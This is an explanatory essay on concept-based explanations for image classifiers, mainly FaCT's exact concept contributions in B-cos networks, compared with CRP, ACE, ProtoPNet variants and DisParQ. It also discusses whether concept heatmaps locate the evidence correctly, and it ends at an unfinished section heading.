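| Concept | Activations | Weights | Total activation | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.9, 0.2) | 3 | 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0.1, 0.1) | 3 | 0 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |

The logit is 2.3. Both concepts have a total activation of 3, so they appear equally strongly in the picture, but A contributes almost seven times as much to the logit as the other. Most of A's contribution comes from the first position, where the later layers give it a high weight.

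Another class uses the same activations with its own weights. Suppose the weights are (−0.2, 0.1) for A and (0.3, 0.5) for B. Then A contributes −0.3, B contributes 1.5, and the second logit is 1.2. A concept can lower a class's logit because weights can be negative, even though activations cannot.

Negative contributions also complicate percentages. In this second case, B supplies 125% of the logit but 100% of the positive contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the share of positive contributions when they analyse a misclassified picture, so their percentages there are not strictly shares of the logit.

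When Böhle and colleagues train B-cos classifiers, they divide the network's output logits by a constant and add a fixed offset before converting them to probabilities. The contributions sum to the logit before the division and offset. With 1,000 classes the offset is about −6.9, so a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, the same as guessing. The offset is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest.

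### From pixels to a concept, and from early concepts to later ones

The lower half of the network works in the same way. For a given picture x, the features at position p are fₚ = Mₚx, where the matrix Mₚ depends on the picture. The encoder multiplies them by eₖ, the row of E for concept k. The ReLU and TopK steps don't break the chain, because for any one picture they either pass a value on unchanged or replace it with zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or 0. An active concept therefore has

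uₚₖ = eₖ · Mₚx

and this is a sum with one term per input number. Adding the terms that belong to each pixel, over all positions, gives a map whose values sum to the concept's total activation. This map has the resolution of the picture, and nothing in the derivation assumes that the evidence for a position lies directly beneath it.

However, the map credits only the pixels that produced a concept's value, not those that determined whether the TopK step kept it. In the example with four encoder outputs, TopK removed the concept with value 0.4 because two others were larger. The pixels that produced those two larger values get no negative credit for the removal, even though changing them could bring the concept back.

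A map of a concept's activation can also differ from a map of its contribution to a class. In the worked case, the second position supplies one third of A's activation but only 10% of its contribution (0.2 of 2.0). An exact map of the contribution requires multiplying the activation at each position by its weight before tracing it to the pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues derive both maps. They saw no noticeable difference in their experiments, so their published pictures show activations.

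With autoencoders at two layers, the same substitution links concepts to concepts. The activation of a late concept takes the place of the logit, and the early concepts take the place of the pixels:

late activation = Σⱼ contribution of early concept j

In the school-bus example, an early "curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of the late "wheel" concept. To find how much the curve adds to "school bus" through the wheel, we have to start from the wheel's contribution to the logit. We can't just multiply 2.9% by the wheel's share of the logit, because the wheel's weight in the logit varies with position.

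We also should not add percentages across layers, because the early concepts together account for the whole logit, and so do the late ones. The 4.3% that "yellow" contributes from an early layer passes through the late concepts on its way to the output, so their contributions already include it.

### Which network the sums describe

Both sums are exact for the network with the autoencoder inserted. They are not exact for the B-cos network that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from, because that network computes with fₚ and the autoencoder only approximates it. Someone who wants to explain the original B-cos network could leave it untouched and add a term for the error:

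logit = Σₚ rₚ · f̂ₚ + Σₚ rₚ · (fₚ − f̂ₚ)

with the weights rₚ taken from the original network. This sum is also exact, but its second part belongs to no concept. FaCT removes the unexplained part by changing the model, so the explanation is complete but describes a slightly different classifier.

The exact sums do not apply to an ordinary pretrained classifier such as a ResNet-50, which has biases and lacks B-cos units. A B-cos version of the ResNet-50 has different weights and can give different answers, so a hospital that already uses a conventional network would have to replace it with FaCT to get exact sums for its decisions.

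Vision transformers are an exception to the claim that pixels account for all of a concept's activation. FaCT's transformer has the same position vectors as other B-cos transformers, so part of the activation comes from position. The upper sum is unaffected, because the position vectors enter at the bottom of the network and their influence is already in the concept activations.

Finally, as with pixels, a concept's exact share of the logit differs from the effect of removing it. The weights wₚₖ depend on the reconstructed features, so removing a concept changes them. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and activations of 3 and 4, and a single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (0.8, 0.6) takes them as input. Each concept contributes 2.30 to an output of 4.61, but deleting the first lowers the output by 3.17 and deleting the second lowers it by 2.69. Experiments are therefore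 needed to test whether contributions at least rank concepts roughly by their effects.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

The usual experiment is concept deletion, which Fel and colleagues adapted from the deletion test for pixels. A method ranks the concepts in a picture by importance. The experimenter sets the activations of the top-ranked concept to zero at every position, reruns the later layers, and repeats this down the list. If the ranking is good, the logit should fall quickly. In FaCT all classes use the same concepts, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could also measure how fast overall accuracy falls.

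The FaCT paper compared three rankings of the same concepts, using eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The first ranking used FaCT's own contributions. The second used saliency, the slope of the logit with respect to a concept's activation. The third used Sobol indices, as CRAFT does. These estimate how much of the variation in the output each concept causes when random sets of concepts are switched on and off. Removing concepts in the order given by FaCT's contributions produced the steepest fall in both the logit and accuracy, on DenseNet-121 and on ResNet-50. The advantage was greatest in the earlier layers.

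In the early layers of both networks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of "always-on" concepts, active in every picture, which they suspect represent the average feature vector. This is plausible, since an ordinary autoencoder can store the average in its biases, but FaCT's autoencoder has none and must use some of its concepts to represent it. Similarly, B-cos networks without biases learned to produce a substitute from the edges of the picture.

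Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the contributions are faithful, and it does show that the ranking finds concepts the network needs. But deleting the average also gives the later layers features unlike their usual inputs, which might break the classifier regardless of the image. Better evidence comes from repeating the test on the early layers without allowing the always-on concepts to be deleted. The sudden collapse disappeared, and ranking by FaCT's contributions still gave a steeper fall than the other two rankings.

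Always-on concepts also make the explanations harder to read. Suppose one of them contributes 1.5 to "school bus" and 1.4 to "fire engine", while "yellow" contributes 0.3 to "school bus" and 0 to "fire engine". The always-on concept dominates both logits, but "yellow" does more to separate them. For pixel maps, Böhle and colleagues subtract the contributions for one class from those for another, which exactly accounts for the difference between the two logits. The same subtraction works for concepts, and here it gives 0.1 for the always-on concept and 0.3 for "yellow". These differences are closer to what people usually want to know when they ask why the model chose one label over another.

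The deletion results are good evidence that FaCT's contributions are useful, but the competition was not very strong. Saliency ignores how active a concept is. On a 7-by-7 feature map with 16 active concepts per position, at most 784 different concepts can appear in one image, so at least 95% of a dictionary of 16,384 are absent. An absent concept can still have a large gradient and rank near the top, even though deleting it changes nothing. Unless the test ranked only active concepts, this alone could explain much of saliency's slow fall.

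Sobol indices were at a disadvantage too. They have no sign, so a concept that strongly opposes the class can rank high even though deleting it would raise the logit. They also take a lot of computation. CRAFT works with few concepts per class and uses 32 rounds of sampling. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had thousands of concepts and could use only four rounds, which still required more than 32,000 runs of the later layers for each picture. The comparison was therefore with a rougher estimate than CRAFT normally uses. FaCT has a practical advantage here, because it needs just one backward pass to obtain every concept's contribution to a logit.

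The comparison omits the obvious competing methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients applied to concepts instead of pixels. Fel and colleagues proved that both reach the best possible deletion score at the penultimate layer of an ordinary network. This holds because only a linear layer follows, and its weights don't depend on the picture. Deleting a concept that contributes 2.0 therefore lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, and deleting concepts from largest to smallest contribution lowers it fastest. For such a layer, gradient times input gives the same numbers as a dynamic-linear decomposition.

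In FaCT, B-cos layers follow the concepts, so the methods give different answers and the proof doesn't show which is best. Gradient times input and integrated gradients would be natural baselines, especially for the early layers, where FaCT's lead is largest. Without these baselines, we know only that FaCT's contributions beat two common measures of concept importance, not whether they beat the best alternatives for the same network.

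### Accuracy and running time

Replacing the features with a sparse reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the plain B-cos network, in every architecture and layer that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, the loss was under 1% at the two later blocks of a ResNet-34. Some loss is expected because the later layers never trained on reconstructed features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest training the whole model in a single stage, which might reduce the loss and could also favour concepts that people find easier to interpret.

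This loss is in addition to any accuracy already lost by using a B-cos network. In Böhle and colleagues' standard 90-epoch training, that was 0.8 percentage points for DenseNet-121 and 1.2 for a vision transformer of the size FaCT uses. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report accuracy for each layer separately. An explanation that links early concepts to late ones needs two autoencoders in the same network, and the loss could then be larger because the late autoencoder receives features that already contain the early one's error.

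Accuracy rises with the number of concepts active in a picture, but so does the length of the explanation. Early layers need more active concepts than late layers to reach the same accuracy. At the fourth of the transformer's ten blocks, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had to allow 64 per position because smaller numbers gave low accuracy. A reader doesn't have to look at all of them, since far fewer cover 80% of the positive contributions to a logit. The others still contribute to the logit, however, so a short list of the leading concepts is only part of the exact explanation.

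A small loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that the two networks behave alike. If the original classified 76 of 100 pictures correctly and the version with the autoencoder 74, they could disagree on as many as 50, because their mistakes might all fall on different pictures. They probably agree far more often than that, given how much they share. But the rate of agreement would be more informative than the accuracy for someone using FaCT's concepts to understand the original B-cos network.

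Adding an autoencoder slows classification only slightly. A plain B-cos DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, and the versions with an autoencoder took 108 to 112 seconds, depending on the layer, which is at most 0.16 milliseconds more per picture. These times don't include drawing pixel maps. Each concept's map takes another backward pass, so an explanation that shows ten concepts needs about ten additional passes.

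### Tracing concepts through an ordinary network

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, gives a similar kind of explanation without a new model. It extends LRP by adding a filter to the formula that hands relevance down from layer to layer:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) mⱼ Rⱼ

The factor mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen concept and 0 otherwise. To explain how "fur" contributed to the label "dog", the analyst starts at the "dog" logit, passes relevance down to a layer with a channel for fur, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels, which produces a heatmap for fur alone. Because each propagation step preserves total relevance, the heatmap's values sum to the relevance of the fur channel, and the relevance of all the channels sums to the relevance that reached the layer.

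This works on almost any trained network, takes about as long as a backward pass, and needs no labels or retraining. The filter also lets an analyst follow relevance from a high-level channel to lower-level ones, as FaCT does with "wheel" and "curve". In VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel that responds to animals on branches. For a picture of a bee-eater, the channel's relevance flowed mainly to lower-level channels for wood and colourful plumage.

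In the worked case, equal activations had unequal effects, and their experiments found something similar in a real network, a VGG-16. Several of its channels responded to buttons and keys and had similar activation maps. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons received positive relevance, while a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were roughly reversed. Merging these channels because they activate together would have lost the evidence that separates the two classes.

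In another case, the heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark. CRP identified the channels responsible, and Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant ones in turn. This showed that the watermark helped the prediction but did not decide it. Channel 361, one of those identified, also responded to similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers.

The same channel shows the weakness of treating channels as concepts. The network also uses it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a name such as "watermark" would be wrong for some pictures, and deleting the channel could make the network worse at recognising classes that use it legitimately. A name such as "thin white strokes" might cover all these uses, but no such name exists for the ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Achtibat and colleagues assume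 one concept per channel for simplicity, but accept that several channels often encode one concept together. FaCT's dictionary doesn't depend on the channel axes, although its directions can mix meanings too.

As with LRP, analysts using CRP must also choose a propagation rule. If an "eye" channel contributes negatively to a unit with positive relevance, the basic rule treats the eye as evidence against the class, while the variant that counts only positive contributions treats it as irrelevant. Analysts often use different rules for different layers, and the combination can change both the ranking of the concepts and their heatmaps.

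FaCT also follows a convention, since it holds the cosine factors, attention weights and TopK choices fixed. If we apply LRP's basic formula to a B-cos network, using the weights already scaled by those factors, we get exactly FaCT's contributions. Suppose unit j has output zⱼ and relevance zⱼgⱼ. The division by zⱼ cancels, and each input receives its activation times the sum over j of the scaled weight times gⱼ, which is the dynamic-linear contribution. FaCT's advantage therefore comes from training the network so that this division gives readable maps, and from sending the output through the concepts so that nothing bypasses them, rather than from a better way of dividing credit.

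CRP can explain the actual decisions of a classifier that is already in use, but the analyst has to choose the rules and accept the channels as they are. Repeating the analysis with a second set of rules would be sensible, as would switching off the leading channels, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the watermark. FaCT makes more sense when someone can still choose the model and accept a small loss of accuracy.

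## Are concepts small patches or object parts?

FaCT allows a concept to be active at one position of the feature map or at all of them. Many other methods restrict concepts more tightly, by fixing their size, for example at one cell of the feature map, or by requiring them to be parts of objects, such as wings. These restrictions are different, because a fixed-size patch may show only sky, and the size of an object part in the picture, such as a giraffe's neck, depends on how close the photographer stood.

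### Segments at three scales

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, limits the size of a concept's examples but does not require them to be object parts. It takes about 50 pictures of one class and divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The average segment therefore covers 6.7%, 2% or 1.25% of the picture. The three scales are meant to capture whole objects, parts and textures.

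Fifty pictures give 7,250 segments. ACE stretches each segment to the classifier's full input size, without preserving its proportions, and runs it through the network. It then clusters the segments by their activations in a late layer and discards those far from the centre of their cluster. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept.

Stretching erases the original size, so a distant wheel can join the same cluster as a near one. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that this works best if the classifier handles changes in scale and proportions well.

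ACE's concepts include lionfish skin texture, lava in pictures of volcanoes and the asphalt under police vans, so they are not all object parts. ACE can still find large uniform areas after cutting an image into segments, because the pieces end up in the same cluster. It is less likely to find a shoreline, since an algorithm that groups similar colours tends to cut along the line between water and sand.

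### Cells and prototypes

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, fixes the size exactly. Each of its learned examples, called prototypes, is a vector with the same length as one cell of the 7-by-7 feature map. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells, and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Only the highest of the 49 similarities counts towards the class. In one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

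During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same species, so every prototype can be shown as a real patch. Training determines where a prototype matches and what it represents. The training loss has no term for parts, and some prototypes represent background. The nearest training patches to these prototypes come from a mixture of species, so Chen and colleagues can identify and prune them automatically. They also crop most of their pictures to a box around the bird, which leaves little background to learn from. ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore show parts partly because the cells are small, most pictures are cropped and background prototypes can be pruned.

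The patch a user sees differs in size from the cell. Chen and colleagues stretch the similarity map to the size of the picture and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of its values. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or a square of about 50 by 50 if they lie close together, whereas a cell corresponds to 32 by 32. The display rule therefore largely determines how big the "part" appears.

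A single patch also doesn't show which of its properties matters. If a prototype shows a blue head, the concept might be the head or the colour. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing each prototype through several training patches. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the reader can conclude that the concept is the colour, which still comes from patches but isn't an object part. Ma and colleagues report that their change works with a wide range of prototype networks and keeps accuracy comparable.

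PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) also learns patch prototypes, but its classes share them. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) adapted PIP-Net to DINOv2 features, with 768 prototypes. The first stage learns the prototypes without class labels, and the second trains a classifier on them. On CUB-200, they measured how consistently a prototype's patches contain the same annotated point on the bird, such as the beak. The score was 37.3% after the first stage and 47.0% after the second. Fixing the patch size evidently doesn't guarantee that a concept follows one part, although a prototype for a colour would also score badly on this test.

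### Letting the shape change

A bird's head and tail are in different relative positions when it perches and when it flies. A rigid block of cells can't follow them. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, build each prototype from four or nine single cells that can move separately. For each place in the picture, a small learned function predicts how far to shift each cell, and the similarity is

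similarity = Σₖ pₖ · zₖ

where pₖ is the k-th cell of the prototype and zₖ is the picture's feature vector at the shifted position. All vectors have a fixed length, chosen so that a perfect match of the whole prototype scores 1. With nine cells, a perfect match of one cell adds only 1/9, so a high score requires most of them to match.

This makes the shape more flexible, but the designer still sets the number of cells and their size. The feature map has 14 by 14 positions, and the explanation shows every cell as a 16 by 16 pixel box. The shifts also depend only on the position in the image, so all prototypes centred there share them. Donnelly and colleagues list this sharing as a limitation, along with matches between prototype cells and image regions with different meanings.

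During development, the cells of one prototype often became copies of each other. Donnelly and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the cells of a class's prototypes towards perpendicular directions. This makes the explanations more varied, but it also discourages concepts such as plumage, which nine similar cells would describe well. The copies may have been a sign that such concepts were useful to the network.

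The gain from movable cells depended on the network. On uncropped CUB-200 images, a ResNet-50 with nine-cell prototypes reached 86.1% accuracy with movement and 85.9% without. With four-cell prototypes, it reached 86.4% either way. On VGG-16, movement raised the accuracy of nine-cell prototypes from 67.9% to 73.8%, but rigid four-cell prototypes did better, at 76.0%. A network can therefore classify birds well under different assumptions about the shape of concepts, so its accuracy is weak evidence for any of them.

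| Method | Set by the designer | Left to the data | Must a concept be a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Number of segments per picture, and so their average size | Shape, position and grouping of the segments | No |
| ProtoPNet | One cell per prototype, ten prototypes per class | Position and content | No, but cropping and pruning favour parts |
| PIP-Net | Patch size and total number of prototypes | Position and content | No |
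| Deformable ProtoPNet | Four or nine cells of fixed size, with ten or six prototypes per class | Position of each cell, and content | No, but the penalty discourages uniform textures |

None of the four methods contains a definition of a part. CRAFT's image crops also fix a size without requiring a part.

### Why parts are a sensible choice

Explanations that point to object parts are much easier to check than ones that refer to the overall look of a scene. If an explanation points to a yellow stripe on a wing, a birdwatcher can find the stripe and compare it with a field guide. Chen and colleagues looked up the image patches nearest to several prototypes and found that the patches for one prototype showed only the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those for another showed only the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

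Small pieces can also make sense to people without anyone labelling them first. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images, five from one concept and one intruder. Participants picked out the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These tests show that people can understand the concepts, but they don't show that the network uses them.

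Another of their experiments addresses that question more directly. They placed segments of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank picture and had the network classify it. The network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. So for classes such as zebra, local patterns are often enough for the network to recognize the class, even when their arrangement makes no sense. The results for the remaining classes are harder to interpret, because the network may need a larger pattern or the right arrangement, or the blank background may have caused its errors.

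The argument for parts is strongest in fine-grained tasks. All birds have a head, wings and a tail, and many species live in the same places, so the differences between them tend to be local. A classifier needs more than the concept "bird on a branch" to tell a clay-coloured sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow. The argument is weaker for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include volcanoes, basketball and other things that people don't recognise mainly by object parts.

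### How large are concepts when nothing limits their size?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured the size of FaCT's concepts. They take the map of pixel contributions to a concept's activation, keep the positive values, and count how many of the highest-scoring pixels they need to cover 80% of the total. They then average this count over the dataset. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a concept spread evenly over the whole image would have a size of about 40,000 pixels, and one spread evenly over a single 32-by-32 cell would have a size of about 820.

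Concepts varied widely in size in both DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer, and across layers. Concept size doesn't simply grow with depth. For example, "wooden texture" is a large concept from an early layer of the transformer, while "bike helmet" is a small one from a late layer of DenseNet-121. Other small concepts include "fox head" and "animal eyes", and "fur" is another large one. The late concepts of DenseNet-121 include "shoreline" and "arches" as well as "ping-pong ball", and those of the transformer include "bathroom tiles" and "branches" as well as "car wheels" and "human hands".

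These examples count against both assumptions. A shoreline and a wall of bathroom tiles are not parts of objects, and a ping-pong ball is a whole object, though a small one. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot the range without giving summary figures, so it is hard to say how many of the concepts would fit into one ProtoPNet cell.

FaCT can measure a concept as large even if it detects something small, because it adds up the concept's activation over all positions before tracing it to the pixels. Suppose a concept responds to any small patch of fur. If a dog fills the picture, the concept is active almost everywhere and its measured size is large, even though each response needs only a few hairs. ProtoPNet could learn the same detector, but it would keep only the best match and display one patch. That fixed patch understates how much of the picture the concept covers, but it may correctly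 show how much each response needs.

"Shoreline" and "arches" are better candidates for patterns that need a wide area, because a small piece of shoreline may look like any other edge between two colours. FaCT's decomposition could settle this, since it also gives an exact pixel map for a concept's activation at a single position. The pixel count for that map would measure how much of the image one response depends on, whereas the published measure combines this with how often the concept occurs.

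### How much the measure depends on the attribution method

The count depends heavily on faint contributions far from the main object. Suppose 85% of a concept's positive attribution lies evenly on 500 pixels and the remaining 15% is spread thinly over the rest of the picture. We reach 80% after about 470 pixels. If another attribution method puts 70% on the same 500 pixels and 30% on the rest, we need all 500 plus a third of the background, about 17,000 pixels in total. The two maps would look similar to most readers, but the second gives a size 36 times as large.

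Such differences occur in practice. In the grid pointing game, the dynamic-linear maps of a B-cos ResNet-50 put more than 80% of their positive attribution in the correct cell on average, while integrated gradients put far less there. With integrated gradients, the count would therefore have to include pixels from other pictures in the grid. Those maps explained class logits rather than concepts, but there is no obvious reason why maps for concepts would not differ in the same way.

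Stretched feature maps have the opposite weakness, because they cannot show anything much smaller than a cell. On a 7-by-7 map, even a concept that depends on a few pixels of an eye would appear to cover at least several hundred pixels. Displaying concepts this way therefore tends to confirm the assumption that they are all about the size of a patch.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report sizes only for FaCT's own maps, so the absolute values depend on how FaCT divides the credit. The finding that concepts vary in size is more secure, because they measured every concept with the same method, and it would be surprising if another method gave a bike helmet and a wooden texture the same size. A direct test would be to blank out everything outside the pixels that make up the 80% and check how much of the concept's activation remains. If most of it disappears, the concept depends on a wider area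 than the map shows, although blanking can itself change the activation.

### Parts return when the task is about birds

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also applied FaCT to CUB-200, where the assumption should be most likely to hold. They used a B-cos ResNet-34 trained on uncropped images, with dictionaries of 1,024 or 2,048 concepts and 16 active at each position. In the third of the network's four blocks, many concepts were parts, including heads, beaks, legs and tails, and different species shared many of them.

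So a method that doesn't assume concepts are object parts can still find parts when the task depends on them. This is probably the best evidence for part-based methods in bird classification, because the method that found the parts wasn't designed to look for them. It also shows that such a method loses little by not making the assumption.

The concepts in the second block were more mixed. Some were parts, such as the edge of a wing, but others were curves or yellow plumage. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also noticed more background concepts, including branches, water and land. A water concept might be a legitimate clue to a seabird or a shortcut that fails on a photo of a gull in a car park. ProtoPNet would prune a prototype like this if its nearest patches came from several species. FaCT keeps it in the model and lets users inspect its contribution to each logit.

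The researchers based these descriptions on concepts they looked at. They don't report what fraction of the concepts are parts, or how much of a typical bird's logit comes from parts and how much from the background. That split would be easy to calculate from FaCT's contributions once someone had labelled the concepts.

### One concept for every patch

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues introduced in 2026, drops the fixed size but still gives each location in a picture exactly one concept and allows at most 16 different concepts per picture. Two of its researchers, Rao and Schiele, also worked on FaCT.

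DisParQ starts from the features of DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, and refines them to a grid of 32 by 32 locations. All pictures share a dictionary of 1,024 prototype vectors. At each location, a softmax gives each prototype a share based on its squared distance to the feature vector there. DisParQ averages each prototype's share over the picture, keeps the 16 prototypes with the highest averages, and assigns each location to the nearest of those 16. A concept can therefore cover a single location or most of the picture, in any shape, although the training loss favors coherent regions.

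Averaging over the picture may put very small concepts at a disadvantage. A prototype with full weight at one location and none elsewhere has a score of 1/1,024, which is also the average over all 1,024 prototypes. A prototype for an eye could therefore easily be displaced by one for a larger patch of grass. During training, Pardyl and colleagues adjust the scores to encourage balanced use of the dictionary, which may reduce the problem.

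In FaCT, "yellow" and "wheel" can both be active at the same position. DisParQ allows only one concept per location, so a location on the side of a school bus can belong to a concept for side panels or to one for yellow surfaces, but not to both. DisParQ uses attributes to record what that one concept leaves out. For each concept in a picture, it calculates how the region differs from the concept's prototype and stores the difference as a code of 16 numbers, each with 64 possible values. This code takes 96 bits, compared with 10 bits for the identity of the concept. Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so they contain much of the information that separates the classes.

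Each concept in DisParQ has its own set of attribute codes, so the yellow of a bus panel and the same yellow on a bird's wing have unrelated codes. FaCT's dictionary is better suited to finding out how much yellow matters to a classifier across all its classes, while DisParQ is easier to read for someone who wants a picture divided into regions with one label each.

This kind of description can preserve most of the useful information. A small decoder reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the picture from the concepts, their locations and their attributes. A linear classifier trained on the reconstruction reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.4% with the original summary. On four fine-grained datasets, accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. On CUB-200, the concepts scored 54.5% for how consistently they followed annotated points, higher than PIP-Net's.

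People found DisParQ's concepts moderately easier to locate than PIP-Net's. In a study with 120 participants, Pardyl and colleagues asked which of four regions in a new picture matched a concept. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% for PIP-Net, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The results support the restriction as a workable way to build a classifier. They do not establish that DINOv2 itself divides pictures into 16 exclusive concepts, because a decoder can recover the summary from many different descriptions.

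Pardyl and colleagues list several limits of DisParQ. It sometimes splits a part into too many concepts or groups unrelated things. Its concepts have no names until someone examines examples or matches them to a vocabulary. Each image gets 16 concepts to cover both the object and the background, whether it is a plain photograph of a ball or a crowded street. The sharp borders between regions can also mislead, because DINOv2 mixes information between patches before DisParQ assigns them to concepts. A patch may therefore be labeled "wheel" because of pixels outside it.

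## Does the evidence for a concept lie where its heatmap shows it?

Any method that finds a concept in a feature map and displays it by position shares DisParQ's risk that pixels outside a patch determine the patch's label. Such methods usually stretch the grid of activations to the size of the photo, filling the gaps with weighted averages. If two neighbouring cells of a 7-by-7 map have activations of 4 and 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 2, although the network never computed a value for that pixel.

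A reader can allow for the heatmap's blurred outline, but not for a feature vector that contains information from elsewhere in the picture. In that case, the heatmap shows where the network represents the concept, but the evidence for it may be in another part of the picture.

### How evidence moves across the picture

Imagine a picture that is a single row of nine pixels, and a network whose layers combine each position with its two neighbours. The middle position gradually comes to depend on the whole row:

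| Stage | Pixels that can influence position 5 |
|---|---|
| Input | 5 |
| After one layer | 4 to 6 |
| After two layers | 3 to 7 |
| After three layers | 2 to 8 |
| After four layers | 1 to 9 |
| After a single self-attention layer | 1 to 9 |

Real convolutional networks spread information faster than this because they also shrink the grid, so each step to the next cell covers more pixels. Each of the 49 cells in VGG-16's last feature map has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, almost the width of the picture. In ResNet-34, the receptive field is 899 pixels wide, about four times the width of the picture.

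A single self-attention layer can carry a concept from one part of an image to another. Suppose a patch of sky has a value of 0 for "wheel" and a road patch containing a wheel has a value of 5. The layer passes the concept on unchanged and adds the result to each patch's existing value. If the sky patch gives 70% of its attention to the road patch, its value rises to 3.5. If the road patch divides its attention equally between the two, its value rises to 7.5. A heatmap would then colour the sky almost half as strongly as the wheel, even though the sky's entire value came from the wheel's pixels.

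However, a receptive field includes every pixel that could have even a slight influence. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, cite earlier measurements in which most of the influence came from a much smaller, roughly bell-shaped region. An enlarged heatmap could therefore still be approximately right for a convolutional network, but this has to be tested.

### Changing the picture outside the box

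A direct test is to change the image only outside the highlighted region. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* for prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, which draw a box on the photo around each match with a learned patch. To their knowledge, their benchmark was the first systematic one for comparing such networks.

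For every test picture in CUB-200, they took the most active prototype, enlarged its similarity map and drew the smallest rectangle containing the highest 10% of the values. They then searched for changes outside the rectangle that would lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. The search computes how the activation responds to each outside pixel, shifts those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this 40 times. A limit on the total change keeps the picture similar to the original. If the rectangle contained all the evidence, these changes would not affect the activation.

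They tested ProtoPNet and three of its successors, all built on a ResNet-34. TesNet compares features by projection instead of distance, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree.

| Network | Fall in the prototype's activation | Mismatch between old and new box | Extra prototypes of other classes that overtook it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
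| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

The mismatch is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. The box moved in every network, even though the pixels in the original box stayed the same, and accuracy fell by 4.8 to 12.1 percentage points.

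The falls in activation are hard to compare between networks because they depend on how each network measures similarity. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. The clay-coloured sparrow prototype that scored 3.954 was at a squared distance of about 0.02. A fall of 23.7% would take its score to 3.02, or a squared distance of about 0.05, which is still far closer than the Brewer's sparrow prototype at 0.31, so the features may have moved only a little. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's similarity function explains its small fall, since removing TesNet's special training losses made little difference. The change in rank is better evidence because it depends only on the order of the prototypes.

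The experiment also looks for the most damaging change, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain. It proves that pixels outside the box can influence the prototype, but it doesn't measure how much of the original activation came from them. An attribution map for the prototype would estimate that better.

Sacha and colleagues propose training the network to ignore what lies outside the box. Each training picture goes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's most active region blanked out. A penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in about half of the training pictures with grey or noise. With both measures, ProtoPNet's activation fell by an average of 1.7% instead of 23.7%, and its accuracy on the altered pictures fell by 2.5 points instead of 8.2. Its accuracy on normal pictures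 hardly changed. The extra pass lengthened training by about 40%.

The random rectangles are worth trying first because they add almost no computation. On their own, they reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised ProtoPNet's accuracy on normal pictures to 78.6%. But on a dataset of car photographs, they left the fall at about 28%, and only adding the penalty reduced it. Neither the rectangles nor the penalty improved ProtoPool much.

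Replacing ResNet-34 with VGG-16 as the underlying network also helped. ProtoPNet's activation then fell by only 7.0%, before any remedy was applied. Sacha and colleagues think the likely reason is VGG-16's narrower receptive field.

### Does the feature vector for a head describe only the head?

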